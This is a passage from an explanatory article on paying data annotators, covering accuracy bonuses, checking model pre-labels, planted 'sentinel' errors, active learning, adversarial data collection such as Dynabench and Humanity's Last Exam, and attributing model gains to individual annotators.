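Raising the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the loss by 75% with a proportional bonus and by about 56% with an all-or-nothing one. To cut the loss by 90% from its level at 100 checks, the company would need 1,000 checks with the proportional bonus and about 5,400 with the all-or-nothing one. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that no other form of contract can make the loss shrink at a faster rate than the proportional bonus.

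All-or-nothing bonuses do worse because annotators respond to better checking. When the check is precise, annotators can aim just above the pass mark with little danger, so they reduce their effort until they run some risk of missing the bonus. The company then has to pay more to annotators who dislike that risk. With a proportional bonus, an unlucky mistake reduces their pay only slightly. The model implies that if annotators didn't mind risk, a suitable proportional bonus based on a single check would be enough. Real annotators probably don't calculate this finely, given how little the pass mark mattered to Ho and colleagues' workers.

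The formulas also don't show which bonus is better with 20 checks, because their constants are unknown. If a vendor offers $1 for each correct answer on 20 gold questions, a 95% accurate annotator expects $19 and an 85% accurate one expects $17, a difference of $2. If the vendor instead pays the full $20 only to annotators who get at least 18 right, the expected difference is more than $10. A proportional bonus could match that by paying about $5.20 per correct answer, but the vendor would have to lower the guaranteed pay to afford it. The face-labelling experiment suggests how workers may react when most of their pay depends on a later judgment.

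### Accurate labels that add little

None of these experiments involved training a model on the resulting labels, so they don't show how much the improvements were worth to a buyer. The rise from 73.7 to 79.3 in the face experiment could mean that workers found more faces, which would probably help a face detector. Or they could have drawn tighter boxes around faces they would have found anyway, which might make no difference. Hettiachchi and colleagues argue that accurate labels on crowded images are particularly important for training, but they did not test this.

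Accuracy bonuses can steer annotators away from useful work. Suppose one annotator labels cyclists in daylight with 99% accuracy and another labels cyclists at dusk with 85% accuracy. If each answers 20 gold questions drawn from their own work, the first almost always reaches the pass mark of 18, while the second reaches it only 40% of the time. But the carmaker's model already finds cyclists in daylight, so the second annotator's labels are probably much more useful. Annotators who can choose their work would learn to choose daylight images, just as they would under a piece rate.

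A vendor could avoid this by giving everyone the same mix of gold questions, or by comparing each annotator only with others who labelled similar images. It could also take most of its gold questions from dusk images, but the carmaker would have to tell the vendor what its model gets wrong.

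## Checking labels that a model has proposed

If a model's pre-labels are 95% correct, an annotator who accepts every one without looking is also 95% accurate. That is usually enough to pass a test on randomly chosen gold questions and earn an accuracy bonus.

Annotators who are paid per box also earn more by accepting boxes quickly. If a vendor pays 5 cents for each box accepted or corrected, an annotator who spends 12 seconds on each box earns $15 an hour, and one who accepts each box after 3 seconds earns $60. But the buyer only needs the annotator for the 5% of boxes that are wrong.

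Even annotators who earn nothing for wrong labels may do best by accepting. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a rule for when a rational person accepts a model's answer instead of working out their own:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

A person who maximises their expected payoff will accept the model's answer when P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β), where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the model and the person are right, γ is the reward for a correct answer, β is the penalty for a wrong one, and λ is the effort of working out an answer. If the reward is 6 cents, the penalty is 2 cents and the effort is equivalent to 1 cent, then λ/(γ + β) is 12.5 percentage points. Someone who would be right 90% of the time will therefore accept the answers of a model that is right only 77.5% of the time, even if they know both figures.

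### The "Bias in the Loop" experiment

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how people handle suggested labels. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make.

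The experiment randomly varied three things. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. Half could also earn a 75p bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

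People reported fewer errors when they had to supply the right figure. They missed more of the wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). This gain disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants.

A buyer should probably worry more about missed errors than about correct labels flagged as wrong. A missed error goes into the training data, whereas a second person can still restore a correct label that was flagged. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the model's labels and another correct the flagged ones. Reporting an error would then create no extra work for the person who reports it, but the buyer would pay two people for every flagged item.

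The bonus had no meaningful effect. It was worth 7.5p per person on average, less than 4% of the basic pay of £1.95, and most people could expect not to earn it. Some of the errors may also have been too difficult for extra effort to help. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

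The first three suggestions made no difference to how people treated the rest. But among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors.

The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. Most of the suggestions in the last seven tables were wrong, whereas a model good enough to propose labels is usually right.

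### Incentive collapse

In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which a company must pay people more to check a model carefully as the model becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li (2026) credit them with the idea in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend it to any payment based on accuracy, and call the problem incentive collapse.

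In their model, the accuracy of the final labels is:

accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q(e))

Here p is the chance that a pre-label is wrong, and e is the annotator's effort, from 0 (accepting the pre-label without looking) to 1 (checking it fully). q(e) is the chance that an annotator working at effort e catches and fixes a wrong pre-label. A final label is wrong only if the pre-label is wrong and the annotator doesn't fix it.

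In the simplest case, q(e) = e and the burden of effort is e²/2. If the vendor pays R for each correct label, the annotator's expected benefit per item is:

R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

Extra effort raises expected pay at the rate Rp and the burden at the rate e, so the annotator increases effort until e = Rp. The vendor must therefore pay R = e/p to obtain effort e.

| Model's error rate | Pay per correct label for effort 0.5 | Accuracy with no checking | Accuracy with effort 0.5 |
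|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 80% | 90% |
| 5% | 10 | 95% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 50 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

The units are arbitrary. If one unit is 10 cents, the burden of fully checking an item is 5 cents, or 12 seconds of work at $15 an hour. The vendor would then have to pay 25 cents per correct label when the model errs on 20% of items, and $5 when it errs on 1%. At the $5 rate, almost all of the money would go to labels that were already correct.

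Yin and colleagues prove two general results. The first covers pay that rises in a straight line with the number of correct answers, for annotators who don't mind risk. To keep effort above some minimum, the expected payment per item, E[W], must satisfy:

E[W] ≥ C/p

C is a constant that depends on the minimum effort. Every time the model's error rate halves, this lower limit on pay doubles.

The second result covers any rule under which an extra correct answer never reduces pay. That includes gold questions, random spot checks, bonuses for high scores and bonuses for agreeing with other annotators. The limit is then:

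E[W] ≥ μ⁻¹(C log(1/p))

The function μ gives the value of a payment to the annotator, and μ⁻¹ converts that value back into money. This limit also grows without bound as the error rate p approaches zero, but much more slowly than the first limit. For annotators who don't mind risk, it rises less than threefold when the error rate falls from 20% to 1%, while the first limit rises 20-fold.

A vendor may therefore spend much less than it would by paying a fixed amount for each correct answer. Suppose an annotator checks 2,000 pre-labels, of which 1% are wrong, and earns a single bonus for getting all of 100 hidden gold questions right. An annotator who accepts every pre-label has a 37% chance of earning the bonus, and one who makes an effort of 0.5 has a 61% chance. In the simple model, a bonus of about 1,640 is enough to induce that effort, at an expected cost of about 0.5 per item instead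 of almost 50. However, 39% of the annotators who made that effort would get nothing. If the model's error rate fell to 0.1%, the expected cost would rise to about 5 per item.

The model also rules out negative payments. In practice a vendor can penalise mistakes by dismissing workers, which could replace some of the extra pay.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary for managers of Bastani and Cachon's research, lists what a company might rationally do instead of paying for careful checking. It could delay adopting the better model, rely on the model alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable model that keeps people engaged.

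### Planting wrong pre-labels

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks, items on which the software deliberately shows a wrong pre-label. The vendor already knows the right answer and pays a bonus to an annotator who supplies it. An annotator can usually earn the reward on an ordinary gold question by accepting the pre-label, but accepting it on a sentinel task never earns anything.

If a share ρ of items are sentinels and the bonus is b, the annotator chooses the effort at which:

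ρ μ(b) q′(e) = c′(e)

An annotator adds effort until the value of a little more, through a higher chance of catching a planted error (a sentinel), equals the added burden. In the simple case this gives e = ρb, where e is effort, ρ is the share of items with sentinels and b is the bonus for catching one. With sentinels on 5% of items and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5 and the annotator catches half of the sentinels, so the expected bonus cost is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per item. The formula doesn't include the model's error rate, so the vendor needn't raise the bonus as the model improves.

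If one unit is 10 cents, the vendor pays $1 for each sentinel caught, or 2.5 cents per item on average. It also has to prepare the planted errors. Each new label costs about 5% more because 5% of the items have known labels.

Although the cost per item stays the same, each correction becomes more expensive as the model improves. In a batch of 1,000 items, 50 of them sentinels, the bonuses come to about $25. If the model mislabels 20% of the other 950 items, the annotator fixes 95 of the 190 real mistakes, at about 26 cents each. At a 1% error rate, the annotator fixes about five, at more than $5 each, and at 0.1% each correction costs about $53. A buyer might then sensibly accept the remaining errors, or pay people to check only the items that the model is likely to get wrong.

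Sentinel bonuses also create a way to cheat that the model leaves out. If every figure is either a cyclist or a pedestrian, an annotator who reverses every pre-label without looking will earn every sentinel bonus and ruin most of the other labels. To prevent this, the vendor also needs gold questions with correct pre-labels and a penalty for changing those pre-labels.

### Whether sentinels look like real mistakes

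Annotators check an ordinary item only if they think it might be a sentinel. In the example, lowering their estimate of that chance from 5% to 4% cuts their effort from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can always recognise sentinels, they can check only those and accept the proposed labels on everything else.

Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make sentinels. One is to alter a correct pre-label, for instance by moving the box around a van. A careful annotator may reasonably accept a box that has moved too little, and anyone will notice one that has moved too far. The other is to reuse real model mistakes that annotators later corrected. Yin and colleagues argue that these are hard to recognise as sentinels because they are genuine. But this collection contains only mistakes that somebody caught, so it will tend to leave out the kinds that annotators miss. Annotators may also warn each other about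 images that come up repeatedly, as some already do with gold questions.

The results of *Bias in the Loop* suggest that the wrong sentinels could badly mislead a vendor. A vendor that planted only mistyped figures might find that its annotators caught 82% of them, and not learn that the same people missed 69% of errors involving the reporting rules. Yin and colleagues suggest larger bonuses or more frequent sentinels for harder items, but these would help only if the vendor could produce realistic hard errors.

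Many airports similarly project pictures of guns and bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' bags, to keep security staff alert and measure how many threats they find. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of these images from a European airport. The screeners judged about a third unrealistic, often because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no attacker would put it. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray but only 8% for bags. The researchers conclude that success on planted threats probably overstates success on real ones, but that the system is still useful, including for comparing screeners.

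Planted errors may also help, independently of pay, by making wrong pre-labels more common. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people searching for a target missed about 10% of targets when these were common and 30–40% when they were rare. Annotators may miss rare mistakes in pre-labels for the same reason, even when they are trying. If 1% of pre-labels are wrong, planting errors in 5% of items raises that share to about 6%.

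Checking a short run of labels with many errors might make annotators more willing to report errors afterwards. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, studied 803 people who sorted pictures of skin lesions into cancers and harmless moles. When they received feedback, they missed more cancers in sets where 20% of the pictures showed cancer than in sets where 50% did. After a set with many cancers and feedback, they were also more willing to report cancer in the next set. A vendor could try starting each shift with a run of sentinels and immediate feedback, but annotators who are more willing to report errors will probably reject more correct labels too. Even Wolfe's lower rate of 20% is far above the error rate of a good model.

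Yin and colleagues tested the sentinel method only in simulations, with no human annotators. One simulation estimated the share of survey respondents who approved of Joe Biden's messages after the 2020 election, using simulated annotators to check a model's predictions of their answers. The method matched the precision of other methods at about 80% lower cost. In another simulation, with protein data, it saved about 70%.

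These savings depend heavily on the assumption that people respond to bonuses as the formula predicts. The method still did better when the simulated annotators put in only 25–75% of the predicted effort. But real annotators may not respond to a bonus at all, as in Beck and colleagues' experiment. They may also reject correct labels, which the simulated annotators never did.

### A bonus for not accepting

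Holstein and colleagues tested a different bonus on 180 real people, who earned extra for working out correct answers themselves. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw a model's label and its confidence in that label, then accepted the label or gave their own. The researchers selected the photographs so that people usually did better than the model on a third of them, worse on a third and about equally well on the rest.

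Each of the three groups had 60 people and could earn at most £1.80 on top of a fixed £1.

| Pay | Labels accepted | Accuracy | Accuracy where people usually beat the model | Photographs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6p per correct label | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| 3p per correct label, plus 3p if the person worked it out | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p per correct label, plus 6p if the person worked it out and the model was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

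Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance of the model's labels, but the bonus that applied to every photograph mostly led people to collect the money without improving the labels. The rate at which people chose to answer for themselves and then gave the model's label rose from 17% to 45%. Some had presumably reached the same answer honestly, but others admitted doing it for the money.

The bonus limited to photographs on which the model was unsure looks better because accuracy rose most where people usually beat the model, but participants also worked more slowly and reported a heavier mental load. By these averages, they produced about 15 correct labels in five minutes, compared with 16 without a bonus. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain in overall accuracy as statistically significant, but it is very small compared with the variation between participants. With 60 people per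 group, it could easily be chance.

### Showing annotators where the model is unsure

A vendor can also direct annotators' attention without changing their pay. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people recruited through Prolific. Each person adjusted the boxes a model had drawn around objects in 15 street scenes from KITTI, a standard dataset for self-driving cars. For half of the participants, the borders of the boxes ranged from blue, where the model's uncertainty about an object's edges was low, to red, where it was high. The other half saw boxes without this colour coding.

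The researchers redrew the correct boxes themselves and measured quality by intersection over union, the same overlap score as in the face-labelling experiment.

| | Ordinary boxes | Coloured boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap | 88.28% | 88.98% |
| Seconds per image | 26.69 | 24.76 |

People with coloured boxes worked 7.2% faster and scored 0.70 percentage points higher on overlap. The model's own boxes already scored 86.9%, and reviewers improved them by about 1.4 points without the colours and 2.1 points with them. The time saving is less certain, since it passed a one-sided statistical test but not a two-sided one.

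The colours made no reliable difference on easy images, where the model's boxes were already good. On images of medium difficulty, they reliably improved overlap. On the most difficult third, people with coloured boxes worked about 2.8 seconds faster per image, but the improvement in overlap could have been due to chance. For the medium and difficult images together, overlap improved by 0.87 points and people worked about 2.4 seconds faster per image. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the model's original boxes, the improvement in overlap on these images shrank to 0.55 points but remained statistically significant. Across all images, it shrank to 0.40 points and was no longer significant.

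The colours seem to have worked by changing which boxes people edited. With them, participants edited more of the boxes where the model's uncertainty was high and fewer of those where it was low. That saves time if the model's uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes, but if a wrong box has low uncertainty, its blue border may lead an annotator to leave the mistake in place.

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest occasionally asking annotators to check some of the blue boxes. Sentinels with blue borders could serve the same purpose, and would also measure how often annotators trust the colour too much. Neither would help with a cyclist the model has missed, because there would be no box to colour. The experiment didn't measure such omissions, since its overlap score covered only objects the model had found.

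## Sending annotators to the model's doubts and mistakes

Coloured borders direct an annotator's attention within an image, but a buyer can also use the model's uncertainty to choose which images annotators label. Suppose the carmaker has 500,000 unlabelled street images and money for 20,000 labels. If it picks images at random, most of the labels will go to cars and cyclists that its model already recognises.

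### How active learning works

In active learning, engineers use the model to help choose its own training data. The carmaker's engineers might start by having annotators label 2,000 random images and training a model on them. Software scores the other 498,000 images by how uncertain the model is about each, and annotators label the 2,000 with the highest scores. The engineers retrain the model on all 4,000 labelled images, score the rest again, and repeat the cycle until the labelling budget is spent.

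A simple score is 1 minus the probability of the model's most likely answer:

u(x) = 1 − max p(y | x)

Here x is the image, y is a possible label, and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives that label. The table applies the formula to three images of a single figure.

| Image | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Motorcyclist | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Dusk | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
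| Dusk and rain | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The annotator would get the rainy image first and probably never see the daylight one. This method, called uncertainty sampling, dates back at least to a 1994 paper by Lewis and Gale. Sheng and colleagues used a related idea to choose which items to relabel.

The 2,000 images with the highest scores may be nearly identical video frames of one foggy street, so engineers usually need a rule that makes the selection more varied. They also need a separate random sample for testing, because a model's performance on the images it is least certain about is a poor guide to its performance on an ordinary drive.

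### Doubts that more labels can't settle

A model may be unsure about a cyclist at dusk because it has seen few such images. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more labels can reduce it. The model may also be unsure because the figure is too dark for anyone to identify. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and labelling more equally dark figures won't remove it. The formula above gives both images the same score if the model's top probability is the same.

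Uncertainty sampling can waste money on preference labels. If careful people split 55 to 45 between two chatbot replies, a perfect reward model would give the more popular reply a probability of 0.55. Its uncertainty would be 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two options. Uncertainty sampling would therefore keep sending annotators pairs like this one, although more labels would only confirm that people disagree.

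One way to separate the two kinds of doubt is to train several models on different samples of the labelled data and compare their predictions. Suppose two models give "cyclist" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for an image. Their average is 0.5, but they disagree strongly, so more labels would probably help. If both models give 0.5, the image itself may be ambiguous. However, models trained on similar data can also both give 0.5 because they lack the same relevant examples.

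Unclear guidelines cause a third kind of uncertainty. If half the annotators label a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist and half as a pedestrian, the model's predictions will stay uncertain however many such images they label. The carmaker can fix this by adding one sentence to the guidelines that says which label to use.

### A hard queue and a flat target

Images that confuse a model often take people longer to label. At the earlier times of 4 minutes for an easy image and 15 for a hard one, if a tenth of a random batch is hard, the average image takes 5.1 minutes and an annotator can finish 94 in an eight-hour day. If 70% of the images the model is uncertain about are hard, the average for those images rises to 11.7 minutes and the annotator can finish only 41.

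If a vendor kept the target at 94, an annotator would need more than 18 hours of careful work a day to meet it. A piece rate that earns an annotator $15 an hour on the random batch would earn them about $6.50 an hour on the uncertain one.

Harder images would also lower the annotator's measured accuracy, so an annotator doing more useful work would look worse on both of the usual measures.

Annotators can take longer when they are sent to examples a model is unsure about. In *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages, with software suggesting questions that they could accept, edit or reject. The median time per question was 37.5 seconds when the software offered the suggestions it rated most likely, and 63.1 seconds, or 68% longer, when it offered the ones a question-answering model was least confident about. Workers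 may have spent some of the extra time repairing poor suggestions, so the figure may not carry over to labelling images.

To set a fair target, the vendor would have to time annotators on a sample of the images the model is uncertain about. It would have to repeat this after each retraining, because retraining changes which images those are.

### Mistakes the model is sure about

Uncertainty sampling is not designed to find mistakes the model is confident about. If the carmaker's model is 98% sure that a road sign is a cyclist, the image goes to the bottom of the queue and no annotator sees it to correct the mistake. Retraining may still fix the mistake by chance.

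Random checks rarely find such errors when the important cases are rare. *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, gives the example of software that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the software is right about 95% of pages of each kind. A reviewer would have to check about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the software had passed as harmless. They would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had flagged.

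Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid people to look for the software's mistakes. Workers on Mechanical Turk submitted the addresses of web pages they thought the software would get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page that exposed an error, after a trusted person had checked it.

At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so Attenberg and colleagues began showing them the software's judgment immediately and awarding provisional points. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the software had flagged, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Others submitted random pages and insisted that the software was wrong. The researchers then split the work into two tasks, one for each type of error, which let them reject irrelevant submissions quickly.

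They also tied the reward to the software's confidence. A worker earned the full 50 cents if the software was wrong and close to 100% confident, and proportionally less if it was wrong and 75% confident. A page that the software judged correctly but with only 60% confidence earned the worker a small bonus.

For comparison, student interns checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of the software's confidence scores. Checking such a sample normally finds more errors than checking a purely random one because it includes more low-scoring pages.

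| Software being tested | Errors in the sample | Errors in workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech filter | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content filter | 16% | More than 25% |

About a quarter of the errors workers found were pages the software had classified as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the sample were near misses. The workers' errors also had enough in common for a new model to learn patterns from them, which suggests that the workers had found whole types of page the software didn't recognise.

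These percentages are errors per page, not per dollar or hour, and searching the web for a hateful page takes longer than judging one already on the screen. Attenberg and colleagues also did not test whether retraining on the errors improved the original filters, and they warn that too many extreme cases can badly distort some models.

### Bonuses for fooling a live model

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a public website for testing language models. A person writes an example, such as a product review meant to sound negative, and sees the model's answer immediately. If the model's answer differs from the writer's, other people check whether the writer is right. Developers can train a stronger model on the results and start another round. In four tasks, including spotting hate speech and answering questions about a passage, between 33% and 44% of all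 examples were confirmed model errors.

This kind of data is expensive. Kiela and colleagues estimate that each example cost about $1 to write and check in an earlier project of this type, compared with 50 to 64 cents per example for two ordinary datasets. They expected the cost to rise as models improved, because people would need more attempts for each success.

The experiment by Bartolo and colleagues shows how quickly that can happen. Workers earned a bonus for each question the model got wrong, provided checkers confirmed it. Only 1.86% of their questions succeeded, compared with 8.8% against an earlier model, although stricter checking probably explains part of the drop. Each confirmed success took about 81 minutes. At $15 an hour, the bonus alone would have to be about $20 to cover that time.

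This resembles the incentive collapse that Yin and colleagues describe for pre-labels. A 15-cent bonus with a 1.86% chance of success is worth less than a third of a cent per question, so a worker who cares only about money would write five ordinary questions and collect the basic pay. Software that offers suggestions can help. Bartolo and colleagues found that some kinds of suggestion made workers more than 30% faster, and that suggestions could raise the success rate more than fivefold.

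### Whether the examples improve the model

An example that fools a model isn't necessarily a good one to train on. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Workers read one of ten passages and wrote statements that either followed from it or didn't. One group saw no model, another wrote against a fixed model, and a third wrote against a model retrained after every round, roughly once a day. Workers in the last two groups earned a bonus only if a statement fooled the model and other workers agreed on the correct label.

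Each group wrote 11,000 statements. Wallace and colleagues trained a model on each group's verified statements and tested it on about 1,000 that experts had written without trying to fool any model. Ordinary statements produced the best model during the first four rounds, but by the end, the updated-model group's did. That group's model was 84.4% accurate, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that model was about 79% accurate.

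The statements written against the updated model were longer and more varied, and each cost about twice as much. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, because accuracy from ordinary statements levelled off early. They also checked whether the data suited only the model that had helped to collect it, a known risk in active learning. A different, stronger model also learned most from these statements, although their advantage over the fixed-model data was smaller.

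However, the benefit did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two outside tests, all three final models performed about as well as the model Wallace and colleagues started with. Similarly, if a carmaker's annotators hunted for errors on ten streets, its model might become much better on those streets without improving elsewhere.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, found that training on questions written to fool a model can give worse results than training on ordinary questions. They randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. All workers earned 75 cents for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. The table shows how often BERT, a language model from 2018, gave exactly the right answer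 after training on about 11,000 questions of each kind.

| Test questions | Only questions that fooled the model | Random sample from workers trying to fool it | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool a similar model | 11.0% | 12.4% | 9.1% |
| Wikipedia (SQuAD) | 42.6% | 51.9% | 56.4% |
| News (NewsQA) | 22.7% | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 23.5% | 30.3% | 35.1% |

Training on questions written to fool a model improved performance on other questions of that type but usually reduced it elsewhere. In the table, the questions that did fool the model were also worse training data than a random sample of questions from the same workers. If that holds generally, a buyer who pays for questions that fool the model should still keep the failed attempts.

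Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the bonus skewed what workers wrote about. Workers seem to have noticed that the model was good with names and dates, and wrote fewer questions about them. In the validation set, 50 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 in an equally large set of ordinary questions. A few workers ignored the instructions and wrote puzzles about the numbers in a passage. These tactics fool the model quickly but produce questions unlike those users ask.

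The evidence is mixed. Bartolo and colleagues used a stronger model and checked every question, and their adversarial data raised the average score on a varied set of outside tests from 52.0 to 58.8. Their training sets had only 2,000 questions, and they note that the benefit tends to be larger when data is scarce. Mixing in ordinary data seems sensible. It closed much of the gap on several outside tests in Kaushik and colleagues' study, and Kiela and colleagues recommend it.

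### When the annotator is wrong

Bad labels are another possible reason for Kaushik and colleagues' result. They had other workers check only about 20% of the questions. A bonus for beating a model can also reward mistakes, because an annotator who wrongly disagrees with the model seems to have beaten it.

Suppose annotators make 1,000 attempts to beat the model. They succeed in 50, and in another 30 they only seem to succeed because their own answer is wrong. Those 30 mistakes are 3% of all attempts but 37.5% of the 80 that earn a bonus. That share grows as the model improves, unless annotators improve as well.

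| Real successes in 1,000 attempts | Annotator mistakes that look like successes | Share of paid successes with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 13% |
| 50 | 30 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 30 | 75% |

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports figures close to this invented example. Over three rounds, workers wrote statements about a passage, and a model had to judge each one as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. At least two other people then had to confirm each apparent mistake by the model.

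| Round | Attempts that seemed to fool the model | Confirmed by checkers | Successes not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 38% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 51% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 51% |

The share of unconfirmed statements rose when Nie and colleagues brought in a stronger model, as the arithmetic implies. Some of these statements were presumably debatable rather than wrong. The workers also had up to ten tries per passage in the later rounds instead of five, which may have encouraged them to stretch the rules.

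Only the apparent successes need checking, so in the invented example a checker looks at 80 items instead of 1,000. If the checker accepts 95% of the real successes and rejects 90% of the false ones, about 48 real and 3 false successes remain, and the share of bad labels falls from 37.5% to about 6%. But if the mistakes are subtle and the checker catches only half of them, 24% of the accepted labels are still wrong.

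Paying the bonus as soon as the model disagrees lets annotators earn money by giving wrong answers on purpose, as some of Attenberg and colleagues' workers tried to do. Provisional points avoid this and still give annotators immediate feedback. Checkers also need enough time, because they see mostly hard or disputed items, and a flat target would give them a reason to approve whatever the annotator wrote.

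### Humanity's Last Exam

The models in these experiments were far weaker than current chatbots, but companies still look for model failures in much the same way, as on the Outlier project that paid workers only if they provoked a mistake. The best-documented recent case, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), is used to test models rather than train them. It contains 2,500 difficult academic questions collected by Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

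Experts competed for a share of $500,000 in prizes, and a question went to human reviewers only if leading models failed to answer it correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for review. Reviewers did not have to verify the question author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

Even careful authors could produce many false successes under this rule. If each attempt were a separate question and authors supplied wrong answers to 5% of them, that would be 3,500 questions. The models would appear to fail nearly all of them, and they would make up about 27% of the 13,000 sent to reviewers.

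In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for science, audited the chemistry and biology questions with human experts and AI tools. It concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

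The organisers replied with lower figures. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers across the exam and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count against an answer. Much of the gap with FutureHouse may therefore come from how each side treated disputed answers.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger review, had experts, assisted by models, recheck all 2,500 questions. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected the wording of a question or the explanation of its answer, rather than the answer itself. On items where the original question or answer was wrong, the corrections raised models' accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. Many correct answers had presumably been marked wrong on the original exam.

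These audits are consistent with the arithmetic of false successes, but they don't prove that the rule about defeating models caused the errors. Nobody audited a matching set of questions collected without the rule, and expert questions are difficult to check in any case. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June Epoch AI corrected 135 problems across its advanced mathematics test and removed 12 more.

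Zhai and colleagues also found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the questions or answers. This complicates a reward like Attenberg and colleagues', which pays most when a model is confident and wrong. When a confident model contradicts an annotator, the annotator may be the one who is wrong, so the submissions that earn the most also need the most careful checking.

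## Tracing model performance back to one annotator

Bonuses for exposing a model's mistakes reward annotators for finding a weakness, even if their labels never help to fix it. To reward improvement instead, a buyer would need attribution, an estimate of how much one annotator's labels changed the trained model's performance.

Suppose 50 annotators each labelled 400 of the carmaker's 20,000 dusk images. If the engineers still have records of who labelled which image, they can estimate how much worse the model would be without one person's 400 labels, though the estimate depends heavily on the method.

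### Dividing the credit among three annotators

The simplest method is to train the model with and without the annotator's labels and compare the results:

LOO_i = v(N) − v(N without i)

LOO stands for "leave one out". N is the whole team, and v is the gain in accuracy from training on a group's labels. Here are invented gains, in percentage points, for three annotators:

| Labels used | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
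|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 20 | 20 | 10 | 22 | 32 | 32 | 34 |

Without A's labels, the gain falls from 34 points to 32, so A gets credit for 2 points. B also gets 2, and C gets 12. A's and B's labels overlap, perhaps because both annotators labelled cyclists on similar streets. Either set adds 20 points alone, but adding the other set raises the gain by only 2 more.

At $10 a point, A and B would earn $20 each and C would earn $120. But if A and B both left, the gain would fall by 24 points, six times their combined credit. A buyer can leave out one annotator at a time to learn whether it can spare that person, but basing pay on the result penalises annotators for duplicating each other's work, even if the vendor ordered the duplicates to measure agreement.

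*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) proposes using the Shapley value, a game theory rule for sharing the proceeds of joint work. The rule credits each annotator with the improvement they bring when they join the team, averaged over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 20 | 12 |
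| B, C, A | 2 | 20 | 12 |
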